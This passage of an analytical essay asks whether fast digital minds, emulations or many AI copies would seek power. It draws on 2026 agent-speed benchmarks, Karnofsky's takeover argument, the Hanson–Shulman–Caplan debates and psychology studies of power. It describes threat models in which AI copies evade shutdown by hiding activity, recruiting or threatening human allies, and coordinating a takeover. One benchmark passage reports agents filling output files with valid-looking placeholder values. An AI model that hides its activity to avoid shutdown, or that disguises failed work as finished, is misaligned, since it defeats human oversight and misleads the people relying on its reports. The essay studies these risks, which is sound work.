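This answer is convincing at a few hundred times normal speed, but less so at a million, where the same web page would seem to take nearly 12 days. The emulation could slow down to deal with people or machines, but then it would have no speed advantage over them. The third item also goes beyond speed, because an emulation that redesigned its own mind might stop being human-like.

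The lack of ageing matters most for long plans. At a million times normal speed, a person who lived for 80 years of their own time would die after 42 minutes of ordinary time. Sotala also describes a possible remedy for boredom and fatigue, saving a copy of the emulation while it is rested and keen and going back to that copy when the current one tires. But each return would erase whatever the tired copy had learned and not written down.

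### How fast AI agents work in 2026

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, give some idea of how these delays work in practice, though they are only partly human-like and their speed relative to people varies greatly with the task.

AI agents are fastest at work that consists mainly of reading, writing and calculation. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than skilled professionals on the software tasks they complete. It attributes this partly to faster coding but largely to agents taking fewer steps, since they look up less information and often write a program in one go.

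The largest differences in speed come from building engineering. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight projects that engineers had already finished, such as forecasting how many people would occupy a building. The agents took nine minutes per project on average, while the engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours, roughly 50 to 1,000 times as long. The agents scored 78 out of 100 and the engineers 84. But eight projects is a small sample, and the engineers estimated their own hours.

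Those nine minutes also exclude the time people spent explaining the work. When agents received the engineers' original requests, only 5% of their attempts succeeded, mostly because the requests left out requirements. Writing a complete request took a median of 65 minutes. Adding this to the agent's nine minutes reduces its speed advantage on an eight-hour project from about 50 times to between six and seven. Someone would also have to check the results, since several agents that couldn't reach the software they needed filled their files with placeholder values that looked valid.

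On ordinary websites and apps, agents have often been slower than people. *ClawBench* (2026) timed them on 153 everyday online tasks. The median time was 266 seconds for people, 593 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 621 for Qwen 3.5. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tested agents on small interface tasks, the fastest setup took 3.7 times as long as a person and the slowest 21.5 times as long. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both benchmarks.

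In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on games and websites that keep changing while the agent thinks. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People succeeded in 72% of attempts and the best agent in 32%. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and people 7%, probably because people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules.

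Tang and colleagues also froze the environment while the models were thinking, which is like speeding the models up without limit. With both models set to reason at length, Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 14% to 70%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 24% to 70%. Each model still failed 30% of the tasks even with unlimited time to think about every move.

Extra time helps less when the world is not changing. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to work on 222 tasks for different lengths of time. The longest time requested was typically 16 times the shortest, but it left the score unchanged on nearly two-thirds of tasks and raised it on only about a quarter. GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times longer on the longest requests, but it often spent the time checking finished work, and in a few cases it just waited for the time to run out. A person might have used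 the time better, but an agent that has finished a task or run out of ideas gains little from extra time.

METR has found that agents often beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fall behind as tasks get harder and budgets grow, according to The Decoder's article *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. None of these tests found an agent that was a thousand times faster than people at everything, so the large speed-up factors in the thought experiments remain hypothetical.

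### Many copies instead of one fast mind

A mind running a million times faster than normal does as much thinking in a year as a million people, who make up only 0.02% of the world's roughly five billion people of working age. Its advantage over those million people is that it does all the thinking in sequence, without having to explain anything to a colleague. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. One person working ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people at normal speed find it only a little sooner.

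For work that divides easily, a million copies running at normal speed would do just as well as one mind running a million times faster. They might even do better, because they could wait for a million different experiments or conversations at once, and none of them would find the world unbearably slow.

Holden Karnofsky used numbers of this kind to argue that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagined a system able to do anything a person working remotely can do. He assumed that training it would take 10^30 calculations and running it would take 10^14 per second. With as much computation as the training took, the same computers could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would be more than 100 times the personnel of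 the US armed forces. They could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their numbers might soon reach billions.

The total depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. Karnofsky's figure is for an AI system, which might need far less than an emulation. If each copy needed 10^18 calculations per second, the low end of the range Sotala cites for emulations, the same computers could run only about 32,000 copies for a year. At the high end, they could run one emulation for a little over a day. Sotala's cautious estimate was that a digital mind could make 12,000 copies of itself by hacking into personal computers. This assumed that each copy needed only 10^13 calculations per second and that computers were 100 times more powerful than those of 2012. If each copy needed 10^18, the same hacked computers could not run one copy at normal speed.

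More minds may also bring less than proportional progress. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter calculated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and blamed the scientific community's limited capacity to notice good work. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A physicist said that many laboratories could do the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, but that later ones were extremely difficult. Copies that shared their results efficiently might avoid overlooking good work but still face harder discoveries. They would also share the original's blind spots.

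Karnofsky also answered the objection that the copies would have no bodies. He replied that they could pay, persuade or threaten people to act for them, and could operate robots. He thought they could avoid being switched off by hiding what they were doing, or by having human allies rent servers and property for them. He expected some warning signs, but noted that revolutions also give warning and can still break out quickly once people see a chance of winning. These replies make a successful takeover conceivable, but each depends on an extra step that could fail. Hiring allies and renting property would also happen at human speed, in view of people who might report it.

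Another objection is that rival companies and governments would have their own AI systems, which would keep any one group in check. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the systems joined forces against humanity. He assumes for the sake of argument that they would, and leaves the question of motive for later. Copies of one person would start with the same goals, but Sotala cautions that emulations might cooperate no better than people do today, in which case 300 million of them could have trouble agreeing on a takeover.

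## Whether a faster human-like mind would seek more power

A speed-up could make a person better able to take power without making them want it more. Whether they would then try depends on what held them back at normal speed. Some writers think people hold back because they are roughly equal in strength, they all die, and they all need one another. A large enough speed-up might remove those restraints. Others think most people hold back because their wants are limited and they have scruples, and both would still be true of a faster person.

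### What holds people back

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a 2019 Facebook argument in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that rough equality between agents limits the harm they do. He wrote that the damage from bad laws or bad goals stayed small and local as long as the only agents were weak humans. More powerful agents can cheat more easily, their mistakes do more harm, and society has less time to react. Bengio was thinking of companies, governments and future AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to a person who thinks faster. A dishonest accountant normally faces auditors who think as quickly as she does. If she thought a thousand times faster, she would have the equivalent of nearly three years to prepare for the next day's questions.

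Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, made a similar argument about dependence. He was commenting on a 2008 online debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argued that even a selfish group usually has a reason not to mistreat outsiders, because it can trade with them or tax them. That reason disappears once the outsiders' work is worth less than it costs to keep them alive, though altruistic reasons would remain. Shulman expected that most groups in this position would at first plan only to disarm everyone else, and would kill only to stop rivals from catching up.

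Mortality limits how much a person can use. James Miller imagined ten people on an island with a fixed supply of food, each of whom wants to live as long as possible. Any one of them might do best by killing the other nine. Minds that could live for as long as they had energy would be in a similar position, with the universe's energy as their fixed supply. Miller granted that this assumes a person who doesn't much value company.

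Fear of death also makes failure worse, which raises the chance of success an agent needs for seeking power to be worthwhile. That chance is (*C* + *M* − *F*)/(*V* − *F*), where *C*, *V* and *F* are the values the agent places on cooperating, succeeding and failing, and *M* is the weight of its scruples. If success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, the contented agent without scruples (*C* = 0.7, *M* = 0) needs a 70% chance. If it has a backup somewhere safe, failure might be worth 0.5, and the agent would then need only a 40% chance.

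However, speed by itself removes only one of the three restraints, rough equality, and only if other people don't speed up too. Backups and long life come from being software, whatever its speed. A single accelerated person would still need other people to keep the power stations running, and that dependence would end only when machines can do the work that people do now.

Thorstad puts more weight on what people want. His refusal to rob a bank doesn't depend on the odds. He says he might occasionally bend his scruples but would not abandon them, even for a great gain. If he is also right that most people find world domination unappealing, *V* is lower than *C* for them, and no improvement in the odds would tempt them.

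This is plausible for most people, but hardly anyone has had to turn down a realistic chance to rule the world. People may also misjudge how they would react. Sotala cites research showing that people who are calm overestimate how much self-control they would have in an emotional state. And what is true of most people is weak evidence about the person who gets the speed-up, who may have sought it because they were unusually ambitious.

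### When better odds change the decision

Suppose that a speed-up raises an agent's chance of a successful takeover from 10% to 80%. At normal speed, neither the contented agent without scruples, who needs a 70% chance, nor a contented agent with some scruples (*M* = 0.2), who needs 90%, attempts a takeover. After the speed-up, the first agent makes an attempt and the second still refuses, although neither agent's values have changed.

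Speed should also improve what an agent can get lawfully. An accelerated novelist or programmer could finish far more work in a year and become rich by selling it. If this raises *C* from 0.7 to 0.9, the first agent needs a 90% chance of success and goes back to refusing. The table adds two insatiable agents, for whom a tenfold increase in wealth raises *C* only from 0.01 to 0.1.

| Agent | Normal speed, 10% chance | Accelerated, 80% chance | Accelerated, with greater lawful gains |
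|---|---|---|---|
| Contented, no scruples | Refuses | Attempts | Refuses |
| Contented, some scruples | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Insatiable, no scruples | Attempts | Attempts | Attempts |
| Insatiable, strong scruples (*M* = 0.5) | Refuses | Attempts | Attempts |

The last agent is the most worrying of the four. Its scruples can keep it honest for an entire human life, but lawful wealth does little to satisfy it. At normal speed, other people might reasonably think it doesn't want power.

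Impatience could give a faster mind less reason to seek power. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) points out that interest rates would seem lower to a fast mind, making investment less attractive. A slow takeover would be less attractive for the same reason. If it took a calendar month, a mind running at a thousand times normal speed would experience a wait of 83 years. If that mind valued a benefit 3% less for each year it had to wait, the takeover would initially be worth less than a tenth of its full value to it. The delay would not deter a patient mind, and an impatient one could shorten the wait it experienced by slowing itself down.

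### Whether a wish to dominate has to evolve

The 2019 argument began when Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, shared an article that he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence doesn't produce that drive "any more than horns do". Russell replied with the example of his coffee robot.

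LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people who could build a superintelligent machine would foolishly give it a goal without safeguards. He argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have no reason to stay on after delivering it. Its designers could also add terms to its objective whenever it misbehaved, much as people use education and laws to correct one another's behavior. If that failed, he said, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power. Zador added that killing people is a poor strategy for a robot that isn't all-powerful, because they would retaliate. He said an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch.

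Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. He also thought people already give powerful systems the wrong goals. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that the company had started with a bad objective. LeCun saw the same episode as evidence that people notice and correct such mistakes. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

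Turner later wrote on his website, TurnTrout, that reading the debate could disorient a newcomer. He thought the participants should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best policy, or a policy it learns. Russell's example shows that an agent can seek power without an evolved drive to do so, but not how often such agents will.

If instrumental goals were as strong as built-in ones, LeCun asked, why don't solitary animals such as orangutans try to dominate others? An orangutan wants food and safety, and power over other orangutans might help it get them. But it probably can't plan a rise to power years in advance, and an animal that lives alone has little use for followers. Orangutans are therefore weak evidence about agents that can make such plans.

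An emulated person would have both possible sources of ambition, evolved drives and the instrumental value of power. LeCun's reassurance that nobody will build a drive to dominate into a machine doesn't apply to an emulation, which would copy any such drive from the original brain. If he is right that evolved drives are the stronger source, an emulation of a domineering person could be more dangerous than a designed machine, and an emulation of a mild person might stay mild at any speed.

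His account of human morality is less comforting. He said that laws give people instrumental goals, such as not stealing, because people want to avoid punishment, but that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. Someone who is honest only out of fear of the police would then have a weak reason to be honest, and would lose even that if a speed-up made the police easy to evade, while someone who has learned to care about other people would still have a reason to be honest.

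The two camps have since moved further apart. Thorstad lists Bengio among the AI pioneers who had expressed significant concern about existential risk by 2023. According to the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), Bengio now argues that advanced AI should resemble a predictive model of the world more than an agent with goals, because even a harmless goal could lead to dangerous instrumental ones. The post also quotes a description of "objective-driven AI", LeCun's name for systems designed so that they can only fulfil the goals people give them, within fixed guardrails. Neither proposal would help with an emulation, because nobody writes an emulation's goals and one without goals would no longer be human-like.

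### A thousand years of temptation

Even if a fast person almost never felt tempted to seize power, they would have much more time in which to give in. Suppose that an agent has a 0.01% chance of attempting a power grab in each year of its own time. Over 60 adult years at normal speed, the chance that it ever tries is about 0.6%. At a thousand times normal speed, it lives through a thousand years per calendar year, and the chance is

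1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

per calendar year. At a million times normal speed, it would pass 50% in about two and a half days.

The economist Bryan Caplan used this kind of reasoning in a 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book about a future economy of emulations. Hanson had suggested that ordinary humans could live comfortably off their investments, like retirees today. Caplan replied that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of them had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, he calculated, the chance per human year would be around 40%. That figure requires about 100 generations per human year. At a thousand times normal speed and 25 years per generation, only 40 generations would pass, and the chance would be about 18%.

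In his response, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He said that he had offered the retirement scenario as "a reasonable hope", without guarantees, and that he could say little about what would follow the age of emulations, which he expected to last only a year or two. In a rejoinder named after the book, *The Age of Em*, Caplan asked whether his argument was wrong and, if so, why. After the two debated in public that October, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson gave a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented on the post that he had meant to say "at most" 30%.

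Caplan's calculation is weak because it treats each generation as independent. The 9.5% figure has the same problem, since the chance compounds only if each year is independent of the others, and a person's character hardly changes from one year to the next. The table compares three ways a randomly chosen agent could have a 0.01% chance of trying in its first year.

| What the agents are like | Chance of an attempt in the first year | Chance within 1,000 years of the agent's own time |
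|---|---|---|
| Every agent has a 0.01% chance each year | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| One agent in 100 has a 1% chance each year, and the rest never try | 0.01% | 1% |
| One agent in 10,000 tries in its first year, and the rest never try | 0.01% | 0.01% |

If character is stable, good behaviour is also evidence of good character. In the middle row, an agent that has gone a century without an attempt has less than a 0.4% chance of being the dangerous kind, down from 1%. But the century is evidence only if the agent had real opportunities during it, because an agent waiting for an 80% chance of success will behave perfectly while its chance is 10%.

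A faster mind may not get opportunities to gain power any more often. It will have more moods and new ideas per calendar year, because these come with thinking time, but opportunities such as a disputed election or a lapse in security depend on the outside world, which runs at normal speed. If temptation requires both an idea and an opportunity, the yearly chance of temptation should rise with speed at first and then level off.

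Large populations already run a similar risk without any speed-up. If each of the world's roughly five billion people of working age had a 0.01% chance of attempting a power grab each year, there would be 500,000 attempts a year. The world could survive that many only because nearly all of them would fail. We should therefore worry more about how likely a fast mind's attempts would be to succeed than about how often it would try.

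Caplan's generations are closer to being independent of one another than the years of one life are, since each generation could contain new minds. But Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy in an interview that he expected most emulations to be copies of the best few hundred humans. Copies of the same person share a character, and all the emulations would live under the same institutions. If the first ten generations left humans alone, the eleventh probably would too, unless something important had changed.

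### Values that drift

Nobody knows how much a person's character would change over centuries of life. At a thousand times normal speed, a mind would live 300 years in less than four months. Hanson thought that after a few hundred or a thousand years, uploads might go mad in some unknown way or become less and less able to learn. Yudkowsky also worried that emulations of clever people who seemed nice at first might slowly go insane, all in the same way.

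Drift could bring back the compounding that a stable character prevents. The contented agent with some scruples and an 80% chance of success starts with *M* at 0.2 and refuses as long as *M* is at least 0.1. In a simple model of drift, each decade of the agent's own time raises or lowers *M* by 0.02, with equal probability. The agent would attempt a takeover once *M* had fallen six more times than it had risen. The chance of this within 60 years is one in 64, since it requires six falls in a row. The chance is about 6.5% within a century and about 55% within a thousand years.

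The model assumes that nothing pulls the agent back towards its old values. But people have friends who object when they start behaving badly, and many have habits and commitments they return to. Thorstad argues that systems make fewer mistakes in applying their goals as they meet a wider range of situations, and that the same is true of humans. On this view, a thousand years of experience might make a person wiser and more settled, but perhaps not if they spent those years alone in a fast simulation, where they would meet few new situations and have nobody to correct them.

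Gaining power could itself cause values to drift. Shulman thought a group that took control of the world with noble intentions might come to resemble the ruling elite of North Korea. He would not be surprised if such an elite, given the choice, kept all future resources for ten thousand party members instead of sharing them among everyone. An emulation might also edit its own motives. Sotala gives the example of one that relieves its stress about friends dying by making itself believe that they are always alive. It may then no longer want to correct the belief.

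### Selection among copies

A population's values can change even if no individual's values do. In a 1994 article, Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who becomes an upload and agrees to be copied whenever the new copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. If nobody stops her, contract lawyers' wages soon fall to the lowest that she or any similar upload will accept. Many human lawyers leave the profession, and copies of her make up a large share of the lawyers who remain.

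Nobody in Hanson's scenario wants power, but he expected that over many rounds of copying, the uploads that prospered would be those whose values earned their line of copies the highest long-term financial return. Uploads that were reluctant to copy themselves would end up with little of the wealth, and those that copied themselves recklessly would go broke. Hanson thought this could happen quickly, because investors would seek out people with extreme and pliable values.

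In a footnote, Hanson added that selection should favour minds for which additional wealth keeps its value until they own nearly everything in the world. This is the insatiable agent in the table. Selection could therefore replace a population that needs a 70% chance of success with one that needs 1%, even if no contented individual became greedy. Hanson also expected these minds to value the returns from any short period roughly logarithmically. Such an agent would be very reluctant to attempt a takeover, which usually means risking everything on one gamble.

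Caplan expected selection to have the opposite effect, because employers would choose to copy humble workaholics who were content to serve. He thought such emulations would be too docile to pose a serious threat, and his 40% figure applied only to the more human emulations that Hanson described. Hanson answered that workers have always varied in how hard they work and how much they submit. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and they were still recognisably human.

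Who pays for the copying probably matters most. Employers who buy copies will look for obedience, which raises *M*. A line of copies that buys its own hardware will grow fastest if it is good at acquiring wealth, whether or not it is obedient. Hanson's economy would contain both kinds of buyer.

### Copies that would die for one another

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. A superorganism could copy a rested emulation for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Its members would consent to deletion, which most people would resist. Shulman thought that working this way might multiply productivity several times over on tasks that take less than an hour.

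He thought some people might already be suitable. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard deletion as little worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it for a cause, like a soldier who would be willing to die for her country a hundred million times.

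Superorganisms could also counter value drift. The group could test a saved state thoroughly, in staged situations and by inspecting its software, and replace each copy with a fresh one from that state before the copy's values had time to change. A government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of such copies, and even assign one to watch each resident. Shulman noted that it could use them to enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent tyranny. Resetting copies to the saved state would also preserve any flaw in its values that the tests missed.

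Shulman's example of war shows how self-sacrifice could make a power grab more attractive. Suppose a first strike would completely destroy a rival country, but the rival's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism would regard the losses as routine because it could replace its lost members as soon as it had built new computers. It would also find it easier to coordinate an attack, since its members share the same aims and don't need a court to enforce their agreements.

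In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values take a lot of resources to maintain and are often unnecessary. Successful organisms and teams enforce a lot of loyalty on a small scale, but nations enforce much less. Copies that work at different jobs learn different skills, and there may be no easy way to merge these skills into one mind. If there isn't, a group that keeps resetting everyone to the same state would have to use a copy that is fairly good at everything but worse at each job than a specialist. Even perfectly shared values don't guarantee that people will coordinate well.

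Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade would bring most of the same benefits. An emulation could agree before its creation that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Keeping such an agreement is far less demanding than devotion to a group. He accepted that copies trained for the same job would share values and coordinate a little better, but saw no reason for this to spread to a whole civilisation. His reply is persuasive about ordinary work but less so about war, where Shulman's superorganism gains its advantage by not minding losses, an attitude no contract could give ordinary people.

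### Fast minds under shared laws

Hanson expected peace mainly because one part of a society rarely revolts against the rest, even when it could win. He argued that short people don't kill all the tall people because they have tall friends and know that blond people might be next, with no way to tell where the killing would end. He thought emulations would leave humans alone for similar reasons, provided that both groups relied on the same courts, banks and governments.

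If people killed the tall, they might go on to kill the blond, because there is no obvious place to stop. Emulations could draw a much clearer line between themselves and biological humans, so they might take humans' property without feeling that their own was less safe. Hanson's later account partly answers this concern. He expected an emulation to have a useful career of about a century of its own time, or five weeks at a thousand times normal speed, and then retire to a slower speed. Fast emulations would therefore have reason to protect slow, unproductive minds that have savings, since they would soon be among them.

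In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky doubted that emulations with ordinary human drives would let biological humans live off their work for more than a week of human time, which would be 19 years for a mind running at a thousand times normal speed. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really couldn't imagine great inequality without the many poor exterminating the few rich, or expected this only when the poor thought faster. Shulman replied that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved murdering and dispossessing an unusually prosperous minority. Hanson maintained that war was rare and becoming rarer, while Miller argued that it was rare mostly because it was no longer profitable.

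Miller's remark connects the disagreement to the formula. If people keep the peace because they wouldn't gain from war, then a speed-up that lets them gain from it will end the peace, except among agents with strong enough scruples. If they keep it because they are attached to one another, the peace could last. Hanson therefore recommended letting uploads live, work and trade with ordinary people, and warned against banishing them to space, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. But friendship across a large difference in speed would be difficult. An emulation that normally ran a thousand times faster than people would have to slow down to keep its human friends, and each evening with them would use up months of subjective time it could have spent among other fast minds.

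## What studies of people with power show

Nobody has accelerated a person, so predictions about accelerated people have to start from how ordinary people behave around power. Psychologists and economists have studied how many people want power over others and what they do with it. Legal scholars have recorded what presidents do when their last permitted term ends. The results give some idea of how much people value power (*V* in the formula for takeover attempts), how firmly they hold to their scruples (*M*), and how they respond to better odds (*p*).

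### How many people want power over others

Someone may want a promotion to gain influence over others or to gain autonomy, meaning freedom from other people's control. The psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues tried to separate these motives in nine studies published in 2016, with participants in Europe, the United States and India. People wanted power more when they experienced it as autonomy, and gaining autonomy reduced their desire for more power. The studies found neither effect for influence over others.

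One of the experiments asked people to imagine a promotion that brought more power but no more money. Most people would turn it down, according to a New York Magazine article quoted on the press page of C-SEB, a research centre in Cologne (*Pressemitteilungen & Medienberichterstattung*). *Power within organisation* (2016), a blog post by the training consultancy Impact International, reports that participants chose autonomy 2.5 times as often as influence. Related experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* suggest that power over others and choice over one's own life can partly substitute for each other, because both give a person a sense of control.

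People lose nothing by turning down an imaginary promotion, though, and they may not like to admit that they want control over others. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) charged people real money for that control. She paired up participants and gave each of them $12.30. One member of each pair could spend up to $2 to change the other's earnings, and spending more allowed a larger change. The partner could do nothing in return, so the buyer had no financial reason to spend anything. Gidseg then sorted participants by what they did over several rounds.

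| Type | Share of participants | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Capricious | 37% | Raised their partner's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once |
| Benevolent | 28% | Bought power and never lowered their partner's earnings |
| Selfish | 24% | Bought power once or never |
| Malevolent | 10% | Bought power and never raised their partner's earnings |

About a third of the selfish group bought power once, so only about 16% of all participants never bought any. Many bought more power than they used, and many paid as much to control their partner's points, which had no cash value, as to control their partner's money. Gidseg concluded that they enjoyed having the choice itself. Pikulina and Tergiman had also found that some people value power for its own sake, in an earlier experiment where people paid a fixed fee to set a stranger's earnings. Instrumental convergence does not explain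 why such people seek power, because power is one of their final goals.

These results are consistent with Lammers's findings. A person can care far more about autonomy than about influence and still pay a dollar or two for influence when autonomy isn't at stake. Gidseg's game shows that a mild taste for power over others is common, but it doesn't show how many people would give up anything important for it.

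Lammers's finding is reassuring about people who can get autonomy without controlling anyone else, for instance by earning a steady income and owning a home. An emulation running on someone else's computers is less secure, because the computers' owner could pause, copy or delete it. To be as free as a homeowner, it might need to control its hardware and the people who supply the electricity. Its wish for autonomy could then give it a reason to seek power over others.

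### Giving people power in the laboratory

Officials who abuse their power may have been dishonest before they got it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing who gets power. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) describes a well-known early experiment that David Kipnis ran in 1972, in which 28 business students supervised workers in a simulated job. Half had powers such as raising or cutting pay and transferring workers, while the rest could only persuade. The students with these powers relied on persuasion in just 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker.

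The students without powers used persuasion every time, but they had no alternative, so that comparison proves little. The differences in attitude are more interesting. Students with powers rated their workers lower, and only 35% of them wanted to meet their worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79% of those without. But each group had only 14 students, so these percentages represent five students and eleven.

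Four decades after Kipnis's experiment, MacLellan searched for a published replication and found none, even after writing to specialists in the field. His own pilot had seven participants. Only two of their 28 attempts at influence involved a threat of punishment, and he suggested that managers had become less willing to use power openly. But all four participants who could offer a raise did so, and raises were among the powers in Kipnis's experiment. The pilot therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Kipnis's result.

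Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) ran a much larger test, reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader anonymously divided money between themselves and either one or three followers. Every leader could keep a default split, choose a fairer one, or take an extra 50 points, in which case the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and took 180 from the followers. The table shows the estimated probability that a leader chose one of the two options that enriched them but left the group worse off overall.

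| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues concluded that power corrupts. Leaders with more power did behave worse, but their scruples may not have weakened. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain. Adding followers spread the loss, so when a leader took the extra 50 points, three people lost 20 points each instead of one person losing 60. Under the formula, either change could alter a leader's choice without changing their values.

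In a second experiment, 168 leaders each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. Beforehand, all the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed taking the extra money. Among the leaders who had not endorsed it, 47% of those whose power stayed low never took the extra money in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who received more power.

Leaders whose power stayed low behaved about the same in all three stages. Among leaders whose power grew, the estimated probability of taking the money in every round of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when they gained two followers, a change that could easily be due to chance. It rose to 39% when they gained the more lucrative option. Better opportunities therefore had a larger effect than repeated temptation, but 15 decisions in a laboratory are weak evidence about how people would behave over a thousand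 years.

The leaders were anonymous, so nobody could punish them. An accelerated person who could outwit the police would be similarly safe from punishment, and the experiments suggest that many ordinary people would take advantage of that. However, leaders who chose the worst option in the second experiment took only $1.20 from each follower per decision. Someone willing to do that might still refuse to rob a bank, let alone disempower humanity.

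### Whether good character protects people

Bendahan and colleagues measured the leaders' honesty with a personality questionnaire several weeks before the second experiment. Honest leaders took less money at first, but they too behaved worse as their power grew. Leaders with high testosterone worsened the most.

DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment, measuring how central being a moral person was to each participant's sense of self (their "moral identity"). Feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behaviour in those with a strong one. MacLellan describes a similar experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, in which participants divided work between themselves and people who were absent. Participants who tended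 to see relationships as exchanges left more of the work to the others, while those who felt responsible for other people took on more themselves.

The disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. A person can score well on honesty without thinking of morality as central to who they are. DeCelles and colleagues also studied the feeling of power, whereas Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders actual control over other people's money. Bendahan and colleagues criticise experiments that ask people to imagine or remember having power, because participants may guess what the researcher expects and usually have little or nothing at stake.

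Other research also finds mixed effects. The review *Interpersonal Power* (2013) covers both prosocial and antisocial effects of power and calls for more rigorous ways of measuring and manipulating it. In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) found that leaders with more followers reasoned less from moral principles. In another review, Guinote (2016) argues that power makes people pursue more energetically whatever they already consider important. If so, power would amplify a person's character more than change it.

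Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer. One field experiment, described in the World Economic Forum's *Why being in charge could be making you worse at your job* (2018), followed 108 managers and leaders for ten workdays. On half of the days, they did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful. On those days they reported behaving more abusively towards co-workers, as Foulk explains in *Being the boss*, but also being treated more rudely by others. Their actual authority did not change between days, so the experiment shows the effect of feeling powerful on people who already had some power. It also relies on their own accounts of their behaviour.

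For an accelerated person, the disagreement about whether good character protects against the effects of power matters more than the average effect. Careful selection could prevent bad behaviour if a strong moral identity does protect people, but if honesty gives no protection, choosing a trustworthy person to accelerate would only delay it. The experiments cannot settle this, because none gave anyone enough power to test a strong conscience severely.

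### Presidents at the end of their terms

Term limits provide a test with much higher stakes. A president who reaches the limit already has great power and knows exactly when it will end. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, on which a president's last permitted term was due to expire. It reports 60 attempts to get round the limit, of which about two-thirds succeeded. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half did.

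In 46 of the 60 cases, the leader first came to power in a democratic election. None of the leaders ignored the constitution outright. Forty tried to amend it, and others replaced it, asked judges to reinterpret it, delayed elections or installed a successor they hoped to control. Versteeg and colleagues attribute this to the value of looking legitimate. The cases also show that a rule gives little protection when the person it restrains can get it rewritten.

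Some presidents held back because they expected to fail. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay on but never tried, because he knew it wouldn't work. Frederick Chiluba of Zambia withdrew his support for an amendment the day before it was due in parliament, when he realised it might lose. Both cases fit the idea that some people's restraint depends on their odds of success, and that a speed-up could remove that restraint. Widespread popular resistance defeated most of the attempts to stay on that failed. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to stop one.

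The gap between the strongest democracies and other countries supports the same conclusion, since evasion is harder where institutions are strong. But presidents in other countries may also have more reason to fear leaving office, especially if a successor might prosecute them. That would lower the value of their best alternative to staying in office (*C*), and the data can't separate this effect from that of better odds of success.

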